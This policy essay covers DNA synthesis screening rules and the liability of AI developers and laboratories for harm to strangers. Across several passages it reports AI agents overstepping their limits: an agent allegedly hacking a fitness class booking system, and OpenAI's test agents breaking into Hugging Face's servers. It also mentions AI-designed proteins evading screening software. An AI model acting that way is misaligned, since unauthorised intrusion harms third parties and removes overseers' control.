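The 2024 federal framework required suppliers to check stretches of 200 nucleotides, according to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). The framework would have reduced the length to 50 in October 2026. Checking shorter stretches makes it harder to hide a dangerous sequence in small pieces, but it produces more false alarms, and a specialist has to examine each one.

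Screening has failed badly in at least one test. In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's knowledge, placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 flu virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped the DNA. The suppliers broke no law. In an October 2025 study described by Hindustan Times, some AI-redesigned proteins also got past screening software in computer tests. The study didn't show that the proteins would be dangerous, and the software's makers sent out fixes before it appeared. But the next generation of design tools may require another round of fixes, which someone will have to fund.

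### The screening policy of November 2026

For years the US government only gave suppliers advice. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) was voluntary, as was its successor. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argued for this approach on the grounds that regulations take a long time to write and are hard to update as the technology changes. The 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal research money, but Trump ordered a revision in 2025, before the framework had taken full effect.

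On 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in that order, the White House issued its replacement, NSTM-6. The new rules will come into force in stages until October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, describes them in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. It must use software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, has verified. NIST will also maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers by trying to get such sequences past their screening. Under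 earlier rules, suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's laboratory. A new machine must refuse any job that verified screening software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The penalties resemble those in the July policy and include up to five years without federal funding and possible liability under the False Claims Act.

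*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of a report in *Science*, reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed it, but warned that someone planning an attack could order many pieces of DNA shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. This would be slow and difficult, so the 50-nucleotide limit still provides some protection, though less against an expert than against a beginner.

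Gigi Gronvall, a researcher at Johns Hopkins, pointed out that the rules apply only to new benchtop machines. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones but doesn't require it. Scientists can also alter a pathogen's DNA in many ways without ordering a new copy. Endy worried about funding, because NIST has a lot to do in a short time and no guaranteed budget for it.

### What privately funded work escapes

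The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (May 2025) found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety and security with enforceable penalties. The main exception is the Select Agent Program, which controls who may hold listed pathogens and toxins, regardless of who funds the work. The two policies of 2026 didn't change this, because the president can attach conditions to federal grants but generally can't impose new duties on everyone else without Congress.

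The gap is considerable. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

The July policy's funding ban covers only federal money, so a wealthy donor could still pay for an experiment that the policy prohibits. If a university that takes federal money for life sciences hosts the experiment, the university must identify the work and report it to the government once a year. The policy also strongly encourages the university to have plans for stopping such research. If the donor instead sets up a private institute that takes no federal money, the institute doesn't have to report the experiment. The government encourages the institute to adopt similar oversight and warns that failing to do so could count against it if it ever wants a grant, but a donor with enough money could ignore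 that warning. The White House acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would take a new law.

The same donor's institute could buy its DNA from a supplier that doesn't screen. NSTM-6 is supposed to encourage screening of all orders, but NTI found nothing in it that would make this happen.

### Why careful suppliers can lose orders

Screening costs money, and the customer gets little for it. In a report by KBIA, a public radio station in Missouri, Gronvall explains that the price of making genes keeps falling while the cost of screening stays roughly fixed. Software does most of the screening cheaply, but a well-paid employee has to look into each serious match.

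Suppose screening costs an average of $10 an order (an invented figure). That adds 1% to the price of a $1,000 gene but 20% to the price of a $50 one. An honest customer comparing two suppliers sees that the one that screens charges more and may take longer, so a supplier that skips screening can win the order without being any better at making DNA.

Gronvall argued for a funding rule under which only suppliers that screen could sell to federally funded scientists, because it would turn screening from a burden into an advantage. This should work for companies with many such customers. NTI points out that those companies may find it simplest to screen everybody, but that a supplier with only private customers still has little reason to pay for screening.

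Suppliers also have to believe that the rule will last. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, asked Congress to write the funding requirement into law because reversals between administrations could undermine the incentive to invest in screening. For example, a supplier that prepared for the October 2026 stage of the 2024 framework was preparing for a rule that the next administration withdrew.

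A partial rule may help an attacker choose a supplier. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out 2030 targets on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. They want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want enough secrecy that criminals can't easily tell which companies would let an order through.

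Screening works better when attackers don't know which suppliers screen. If 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those would recognise a particular order, an attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 72% chance of being noticed, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen has almost no chance of being noticed. However, scientists with federal grants need to know which suppliers have certificates, and anyone else who finds out can look for suppliers without them.

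Secrecy also makes progress harder to measure. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide. Some of the others may screen without disclosing it, so the share that screens is probably higher.

### When AI companies ask DNA suppliers to do more

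GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) describes an open letter, published on 3 June 2026, in which a group of biologists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Making these mandatory in the United States would take an act of Congress. HEAL Security's *Open Letter* (2026), a repost of the same article, presents screening as a rare point of agreement and says the coalition includes the chief executives of the major AI companies.

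These executives may have had a self-interested reason to ask for this precaution, since other companies would have to take it. An AI company annoys its own customers when it makes its model refuse more biology questions, but stricter screening by a DNA supplier annoys only the supplier's customers. After an attack, the AI company could also argue that the supplier had the last chance to stop it.

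But the DNA supplier may well be the right party to ask. In the invented attack in the previous section, screening by the supplier prevented the most harm per dollar. Screening also works against people who never used AI, and against those who downloaded an open model that its developer can no longer control. According to NTI, major American synthesis companies have endorsed screening legislation that would cover the whole US market. Their support is unsurprising, since firms that already pay for screening lose orders to firms that don't.

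So the request adds a useful barrier. It would shift responsibility only if AI companies then did less themselves, for example by letting more customers ask about dangerous viruses on the assumption that screening would catch the order. That would be a mistake, because the two barriers aren't independent. The study of redesigned proteins suggests that AI could help an attacker get past the screening as well as plan the attack. A DNA supplier can't test the newest model before its release, but the model's developer can. The developer should therefore be responsible for testing whether its model can defeat screening and for warning the people who maintain the screening software. It could reasonably pay part of their costs too.

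Screening DNA orders does nothing about an accident in a laboratory that ordered its DNA legitimately, or about a pathogen that somebody collected from nature. Gronvall called screening one tool among many, and wanted more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, which would help against a pandemic from any source.

### Bills in Congress, and rules in Britain and Europe

Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would extend screening beyond federally funded science. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) shows that the House bill dates from 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Neither bill had become law by 12 November, when NTI urged their sponsors to combine them and aim to pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and supporters would have to reintroduce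 it.

NTI wants the combined bill to cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules and would then review them every two years, which partly answers the objection that regulations can't keep up with the technology. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a similar proposal by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar. Their Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act would require all suppliers that sell to American customers to carry out screening, and would check them through audits and attempts to trick them. States can also legislate, and a bill, AB 1864, has come before California's legislature. A California law could matter nationally if it bound the large suppliers based there.

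Britain published screening guidance in 2024, but suppliers and customers don't have to follow it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require companies selling in the European Union to screen, regardless of who funds the buyer. American rules may also spread abroad, since foreign suppliers must meet American conditions to sell to American customers. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, think this could make screening common worldwide without a treaty.

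Unlike the United States, Britain and the EU have laws on experiments with genetically modified microbes that apply to private laboratories as well as public ones. A laboratory must notify the authorities before it starts such work and needs their consent for the more dangerous classes. A British company that wanted to use its own money to make a virus more transmissible would generally have to ask the authorities first, while an American company would have to ask mainly if the virus was on the Select Agent list.

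But the British and European laws are mostly about containment. An inspector checks whether the laboratory can keep the microbe in, and is much less concerned with whether anyone should create it or publish instructions for making it. When the Dutch government wanted a say in the ferret paper's publication in 2012, it had to rely on export controls, and made Fouchier apply for a licence to send his manuscript to an American journal.

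## Can liability make developers pay for harm to strangers?

People injured by a careless AI company or laboratory can usually sue it, even if they never dealt with it. The prospect of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to take care, but that reason is weaker when strangers lose only money, when a criminal does the harm, or when the damage exceeds what the developer owns. Outside copyright cases, no court appears to have ordered the developer of a general-purpose AI model to compensate someone who never used it. Several bills in Congress would make such claims easier. New European rules on defective products apply from 9 December 2026, but they would not have helped Hugging Face.

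### What a developer expects to pay

The developer in the invented example can spend $80 million to halve its 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. If it expects to pay for all the harm, the precaution reduces its expected damages by $500 million. The precaution is worth buying as long as the developer expects to pay for more than 16% of the harm, because 16% of $500 million is $80 million.

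Several things can push the share below 16%. Some victims never learn that AI was involved. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who steals a woman's bank password with a model's help. Others lose too little to bother suing. In an Australian case described in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), a man asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. Those who do sue may wait years for a judgment, and most settle first.

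### Negligence and strict liability

Under *negligence*, a developer pays for the harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under *strict liability* it pays no matter how careful it was.

In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. By that test, it would be negligent to skip an $80 million precaution that prevents $500 million of expected harm. Courts rarely have such figures, so they look at safety laws, industry standards and expert opinion.

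If the court judges care correctly and the developer can pay, both negligence and strict liability lead it to buy the precaution. But the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that the two rules have different effects on how much dangerous work goes ahead. Even with the precaution, the project carries $500 million of expected harm. Suppose it would earn the developer $300 million and benefit nobody else. Under negligence, the developer buys the $80 million precaution, owes no damages and makes $220 million, although the project costs society $580 million. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose $280 million, so it drops the project.

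| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Level of care | The precautions a court would demand | Any precaution that saves more in damages than it costs |
| Amount of activity | Too much, because the developer ignores harm that care can't prevent | About right if the developer keeps the full benefit, too little if others get much of it |
| What a victim must prove | Harm, its cause and a lack of reasonable care | Harm and its cause |
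| Who bears harm that happens despite care | The victim | The developer |

Strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of. A negligence rule can discourage them from looking for dangers, because a record of what they found may help a victim prove carelessness. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by reviewing its own test runs, and a company that feared negligence suits might hesitate to do the same. Strict liability only partly solves this problem, because a company that keeps no records is also harder to identify as the cause of the harm.

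Negligence is the usual rule in America and Britain. American courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that frontier AI could conceivably join them, but courts seldom add to the list, and they usually don't apply the rule to something dangerous after its maker has sold it. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. A laboratory that keeps a deadly, contagious virus looks more like someone who keeps a wild animal, because it still has the virus, few others in the area keep one, and the virus can get out even when everyone is careful.

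Makers of defective products can also be liable without proof of carelessness. But in many American states, someone who sues over a product's design has to show that a safer design was practical, which is close to proving negligence. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against a chatbot company after her son's death. Her son had used the chatbot himself, so the ruling doesn't establish what the company would owe a stranger.

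### What a stranger has to prove

A victim who relies on negligence must show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it broke the duty, and that this caused her harm. The duty is often the easiest of these to prove, because a company owes reasonable care to anyone it foreseeably puts at risk of injury or property damage, and a contract with somebody else can't remove that duty. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a guide by the law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that one large provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Those terms may decide which of the two companies ultimately pays, but a stranger who never signed them can still sue either one.

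The duty is less certain when a criminal does the harm, because people generally have no duty to prevent other people's crimes. Survivors and victims' families have sued OpenAI over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, and one plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anybody (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It faces similar suits in California over a mass shooting in Canada. Since 1976, California's courts have required psychotherapists to take reasonable steps to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI argues that this standard shouldn't apply to it (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). The comparison is imperfect because a therapist knows each patient, while a chatbot company would have to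 monitor an enormous number of private conversations. But developers already monitor some conversations for signs of weapons work.

To show that the developer broke its duty, the victim normally has to name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Not building the model doesn't usually count as one. The Hugging Face break-in would be an unusually easy case, because OpenAI admits that monitors it already used elsewhere would have raised the alarm sooner, but few victims will have such an admission. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios, points out that a court can sometimes infer fault from the event alone, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. Fault would be harder to infer if a model had answered a dangerous biology question, because a careful company's model might have answered it too.

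### Harm through a criminal's hands

The victim must also show that the harm would probably not have happened without the developer's carelessness. Suppose a careless developer's model makes beginners 1.4 times as likely to succeed in making a virus, the central estimate from the pooled results of the trial by Hong and colleagues. For every ten attackers who would have succeeded anyway, four more succeed because of the model. The chance that any particular successful attack depended on the model is then 4 in 14, or 29%. A court that requires more than 50% would reject the claim unless other evidence, such as the attacker's chat history, showed that the model had been decisive. On statistics alone, the developer would pay nothing unless its model more than doubled the success rate, even if the model led to many additional attacks.

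Even if the attack did depend on the model, the court may decide that the attacker's crime relieves the developer of liability. Modern American courts generally ask whether the misuse was foreseeable. Developers' own safety documents make foreseeability hard to deny. OpenAI, for example, rates its biology model High for the help it might give a novice. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that judges can interpret foreseeability broadly or narrowly, and that some have protected gun makers from suits over misuse that was plainly foreseeable.

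OpenAI has also argued in the Florida cases that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The families amended their claims, and OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 25 November 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). A ruling that the claims can proceed would matter beyond shootings, because a victim of an engineered virus would face the same objections.

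A laboratory escape may involve no criminal, but the victim has to trace the microbe to its source to win damages. In 1979 a court acquitted the University of Birmingham of breaking safety law in connection with Janet Parker's death, after experts disagreed about how the smallpox virus had reached her. Nobody who caught the 1977 flu could have proved which institution to sue.

### When a stranger loses only money

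Two English cases about the laboratories at Pirbright show how much harm the law can leave uncompensated. In *Weller & Co v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966), the judge assumed for the sake of argument that the institute had let foot-and-mouth virus escape and infect nearby cattle. Officials closed the cattle markets at Guildford and Farnham, and the auctioneers lost their commissions.

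The judge held that the institute owed a duty to the owners of the cattle, whose property the virus could damage, but not to the auctioneers, who had lost only money, even though anyone could have foreseen that loss. English law also imposes strict liability for dangerous things that escape from someone's land, but the auctioneers couldn't rely on that rule because they had no land for the virus to reach.

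After the virus escaped from Pirbright in 2007, the government restricted livestock movements across a much wider area than the one where animals fell ill. Farmers with healthy animals sued the Institute for Animal Health, the government, and Merial, a vaccine company that shared the site. In *D Pride & Partners v Institute for Animal Health* (2009), the judge followed the same rule and rejected their claims without a full trial, even though the farmers' losses were real and the restrictions were a predictable result of an escape.

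Courts have a sensible reason for this rule. Hauliers, feed merchants and nearby pubs also lose money when a market closes, and a laboratory that had to compensate them all would face claims with no obvious end. Some people's financial losses are also offset by other people's gains. If farmers sold their cattle at a market in the next county, the auctioneers there earned the commissions that Weller lost. Making the institute pay Weller's full loss would then have overstated the harm to society, though there is no such offsetting gain when healthy animals can't be sold at all.

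Most American courts follow a similar rule. In 2019 California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near Los Angeles recover income they lost when a huge gas leak drove away their customers. If an engineered virus closed a city, the rule would stop most of its restaurants and theatres from recovering their lost income. The family of a patient who died when an AI agent crashed a hospital's network would have a much stronger claim than a firm that lost business because its bank was offline.

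Hacking laws fill part of the gap. According to Dickinson Wright, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim with at least $5,000 of losses sue whoever broke into a computer, but the break-in must be intentional. Nobody at OpenAI meant its agents to enter Hugging Face's servers. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, has sued OpenAI over the hack under a California hacking law, and argues that a company can't escape liability by blaming its AI. The case may show whether a court will treat a developer as having intended what its agents did.

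### Rulings on claims by non-users

The few rulings on harm to non-users mostly concern false statements. In 2023 ChatGPT wrongly told a journalist that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled against him without a trial. The journalist hadn't believed the claim, OpenAI had warned users that its model made mistakes, and Walters hadn't shown that he lost anything. The judge also found that releasing a model that could make such errors wasn't negligent in itself.

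Robby Starbuck, a conservative commentator, has got further. He says that Google's AI falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss his case, as Reason's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) describes. She decided only that he would have a valid claim if what he alleged were true, and Delaware asks at this stage only whether the allegations are conceivable. (One of them, that about 2.8 million people saw the statements, comes from Google's AI itself.)

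A third case, *St. Clair v. X.AI*, is closer to the problem of misuse. A woman says that unnamed users got xAI's chatbot to turn photographs of her into sexual images, and she has sued only the company. Her claims include negligence, strict liability for a defective design and public nuisance, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026). If she wins, strangers will have a precedent for suing a developer when they can't find the person who misused its model.

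### When the damage exceeds what the developer owns

Even if a stranger can overcome all these obstacles, a developer worth only $100 billion still has a reason to skip the precaution in the example. It can't pay more than that, so its expected damages are $100 million without the precaution and $50 million with it. The precaution would cost the developer $80 million and save it only $50 million.

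Shavell called this the *judgment-proof problem* in 1986. A defendant is judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay the damages a court would award. Under strict liability, a developer would have to be worth at least $160 billion for this precaution to pay for itself. Its stock market value may overstate what it could pay, since much of that value rests on expected future sales, which might disappear on the day of the disaster.

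Shavell also pointed out that this problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that buys the precaution has taken reasonable care and owes nothing if harm occurs. Spending $80 million on the precaution therefore saves it the whole $100 million it would otherwise expect to pay, so it buys the precaution. A developer worth as little as $80 billion would do the same.

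That advantage depends on the court making a careless developer pay for any disaster that follows, including the half that the precaution would not have prevented. If the court can tell which disasters the precaution would have prevented, the careless developer pays only for those, and the precaution saves it $50 million again. If nobody can tell, victims can show only a 50% chance that the precaution would have saved them. That falls just short of "more likely than not", so the developer might owe nothing.

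### Making small accidents pay for large ones

Compulsory insurance could make more money available, up to a point. Gabriel Weil proposes a different remedy for cases where courts couldn't collect after a catastrophe. He argues that after a smaller accident of the same kind, they should charge the developer for the risk of the catastrophe. The charge would be *punitive damages*, which a court adds to compensation for the victim's own loss.

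In the example, the expected catastrophic loss is $1 billion. If a related lesser accident has a 1% chance of happening, the court would add $1 billion ÷ 1% = $100 billion. The developer would then expect to pay 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion, the same as if it could pay for the catastrophe itself. If the $80 million precaution halved the chance of both accidents, it would reduce the developer's expected payments by $500 million, so the developer would buy it.

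The calculation works only if lesser accidents are fairly common. The table shows what happens to a developer worth $100 billion if they are not, excluding compensation for the lesser accident itself.

| Chance of a lesser accident | Punitive damages needed | What the developer expects to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| 0.2% | $500 billion | $200 million |
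| 0.1% | $1 trillion | $100 million |

In the last row, the remedy adds nothing to the $100 million that the developer would already expect to pay after a catastrophe. But it helps in the third row, where the precaution would save the developer $100 million and so would still be worth buying.

The effect of the charge also depends on whether the same precautions prevent both accidents. Suppose a cheap filter stops nine out of ten lesser accidents but does nothing to prevent the catastrophe. If the charge stays at $100 billion, the developer's expected payment falls from $1 billion to $100 million, and the public is no safer from the catastrophe. A court could raise the charge to $1 trillion because the lesser accidents are now rarer, but it couldn't collect the money. Weil would limit the remedy to accidents whose prevention would also reduce the larger risk, so the court would have to identify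 those accidents.

The July break-in at Hugging Face looks like a suitable case for this remedy, because better isolation and monitoring of agents would make a similar intrusion less likely, and would probably make a much worse one less likely too. The remedy works poorly for engineered viruses. A beginner who fails to make one usually harms nobody, so there is no lesser accident to sue over.

A laboratory worker's infection is a natural warning of a pandemic, but no laboratory could pay for the expected deaths if it were charged for them only when a worker was infected. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates imply 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year and a 0.2% chance of an infection. Dividing the deaths by that chance gives a charge for at least 1 million deaths, and as many as 700 million, for each infected worker.

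Fouchier would dispute the risk estimate by a factor of millions, and a jury would have to choose between the two figures. Weil's formula needs the chance of a catastrophe, the size of the loss and the chance of the lesser accident, and an error in any of them changes the award in proportion. Even a rough charge might be closer to the right amount than charging developers nothing, as happens now. But a developer's internal risk estimates would be the best evidence against the developer in court, so developers would have a reason not to make any.

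Existing law is a further obstacle. American courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that the Constitution would allow few awards of ten or more times the compensation, and in 2007 that juries can't punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. A $100 billion charge would be 10,000 times a $10 million compensation award, and almost everyone it concerned would be outside the case. Weil's supporters can point to a 1993 decision in which the court took into account harm that might have happened but didn't. But they would probably still need new legislation, which they would then have to defend in court.

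### The case for negligence

Strict liability can stop projects that would do more good than harm. Suppose a project would earn its developer $400 million and bring another $1.6 billion of benefits to patients, other researchers and the public. The precaution costs $80 million and leaves $500 million of expected harm, so the project would cost society $580 million and is well worth running. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay the full $580 million and lose $180 million, so it would cancel the project. Under negligence, it would pay only for the precaution and go ahead.

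Van der Merwe and colleagues take this danger seriously and do not say which mixture of the two rules would be best. The danger is smaller if Weil is right that developers and their customers capture most of the benefits. Their share of the benefits is probably low for basic research and for models that anyone can download, and higher for a product sold to banks.

Another advantage of negligence is that the developer learns what it did wrong. Calo expects negligence liability to make companies improve their testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Strict liability seems better suited to accidents during a developer's own tests, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, because the developer controls the test and the victims gain little from it. The argument for negligence is stronger when a user misuses a model that millions of others use harmlessly.

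Neither rule corrects a developer's mistaken belief that its model is safe. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the companies most willing to release models may be those that most underestimate the danger, and therefore what they will owe. This is another instance of the unilateralist's curse, and it is one reason Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they could have only one.

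### What Weil thinks liability can't do

Weil wants liability to be at the centre of AI policy, but he acknowledges that it can't make companies do enough safety research, because anyone can use the results without paying for them. He suggests prizes and subsidies to encourage that research. He also considers liability unsuited to harms such as election interference, where no particular person suffers an injury that a court could put a price on.

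Some contributions to danger are too indirect for liability. If a developer publishes details of how it trained a model, lagging rivals may catch up and the leaders may cut corners to stay ahead. Weil doesn't think a court could or should hold the developer that published the details responsible for what follows. Governments are another exception, since they are often immune from lawsuits and officials worry more about politics than about damages paid from public funds. Finally, Weil's own remedy fails if no lesser accident comes before a catastrophe, because a developer that expects none has no reason to fear punitive damages.

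### American law and the proposals to change it

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks have argued that existing liability law would be more effective than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). But under a federal policy framework summarised by The Fulcrum, developers shouldn't be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. Together, these positions would leave developers liable for agents that go beyond their instructions but would defeat claims like those of the Florida families.

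On 9 November 2026, Dickinson Wright wrote that there was still no federal statute on liability for AI agents. Members of Congress have made several proposals to change that.

The CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released as a draft on 7 October, is the most directly concerned with strangers. It would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). How much it helped would depend on which obstacle it removed, since an easier burden of proof would not help a business whose loss the courts don't recognise.

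Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. The bill deals with hacking and, according to MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, would make both operators and developers liable. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards.

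The bill would largely solve the problem of intent in the present hacking law. A developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing, so this would not be strict liability. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop dangerous conduct before it did more damage, whether or not the developer had money to pay. Murphy has stressed the threat of prison for executives, which could deter them even if their company couldn't pay. But the bill would do nothing about a model that helps someone make a biological virus.

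The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in September 2025, is broader. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over a defective design or a failure to warn. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a company that deployed a model could be liable if it altered or misused the model, but could ask the court to drop it from the case if the developer was available and solvent. A Senate Judiciary Committee summary indicates that the act would also cover harm from before it became law, in lawsuits filed afterwards. That could help earlier victims, but it can't change what developers have already done.

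A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, goes further in places. It would treat the frontier developer as the manufacturer unless someone else had altered the AI model substantially and unforeseeably. The developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own, or use contracts to shift its liability to other businesses.

By contrast, Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which OpenAI supported in 2026, would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The protection would have applied if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety plans and reports. The bill does not appear to have become law.

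The shield would have removed ordinary negligence claims for the disasters that developers are least able to pay for. This would have weakened deterrence for the smaller of these disasters, since a company worth $100 billion can easily pay for $1 billion of damage. A developer might argue that little deterrence would be lost because it couldn't pay anyway, but that applies only to the worst disasters.

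### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies, through national laws, to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product, but exempts free, open-source software unless someone supplies it as part of a business. Anyone injured by a defective product, including a bystander, can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

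The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if it refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the victim shows that whatever is presumed is likely. The company can then try to rebut these presumptions. It can also generally escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which may help the maker of a new kind of model.

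The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless its owner uses it only for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work at all. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a similar rule wouldn't have helped the Pirbright farmers whose animals were healthy. Hugging Face couldn't claim either, because the directive doesn't compensate companies. The directive also doesn't make a manufacturer liable for a product it never put on the market, and OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to a research model that it used only internally. Some of the most dangerous AI work is therefore outside the directive until the developer releases the result.

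A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped with such cases. The European Commission put it forward in 2022 to cover fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. If an AI agent breaks into a European company's systems, the company must still rely on national law, which varies by country.

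## Who pays when the loss exceeds what a developer owns?

If a developer can't pay for a disaster, the victims bear the rest of the loss unless an insurer, the developer's competitors or the state has agreed to pay. Compulsory insurance could also give the developer a reason to prevent the disaster, because the developer would pay for the risk in advance every year. But insurers now sell AI cover in the tens of millions of dollars, while a pandemic could cost trillions. American nuclear law deals with a similar gap by making every reactor owner contribute after an accident, up to a total of about $16.3 billion, but nobody has promised to pay for losses above that.

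### How insurance could make the precaution worth buying

In the invented example, a developer worth $100 billion skips the $80 million precaution because it has too little to lose. The precaution cuts the chance of disaster by 0.05 percentage points, so it pays for itself only if the developer has at least $160 billion at stake.

Suppose the law makes this developer liable for up to $200 billion and requires it to insure the whole amount. Before the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium is $200 million without the precaution and $100 million with it. Spending $80 million on the precaution now saves the developer $100 million in premiums, even though it could never have paid $200 billion itself.

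Insurance encourages developers to take precautions only if the insurer can tell whether they have taken them and lowers the premium when they have. Otherwise insurance makes things worse because of *moral hazard*, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss.

| Arrangement | What the precaution saves the developer |
|---|---|
| No insurance | $50 million |
| Full insurance, with a lower premium for taking the precaution | $100 million |
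| Full insurance, with the same premium either way | Nothing |
| Same premium either way, but the developer pays the first $60 billion of any loss | $30 million |

Insurers commonly leave the first part of a loss with the customer, as in the last row. That restores some of the customer's incentive to prevent losses, but not enough for the customer to buy an $80 million precaution.

Insurance can also correct a developer's misplaced confidence. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, points out that insurance turns a very uncertain future cost into a definite present one. A company that believes its model is safe can ignore a possible lawsuit, but it can't ignore a premium based on an insurer's estimate of the risk. Insurers can be overconfident too, and when several compete for a customer, the one that most underestimates the risk tends to offer the lowest price.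 Because insurers know this, they usually charge more when a risk is very uncertain.

### Why disasters are hard to insure

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions for insuring a risk. Losses should happen by chance and mostly independently of each other. The insurer should be able to estimate their likelihood and size, and the largest possible loss should be limited. Both sides must find the premium acceptable, and the customer shouldn't cause losses on purpose or become careless once insured.

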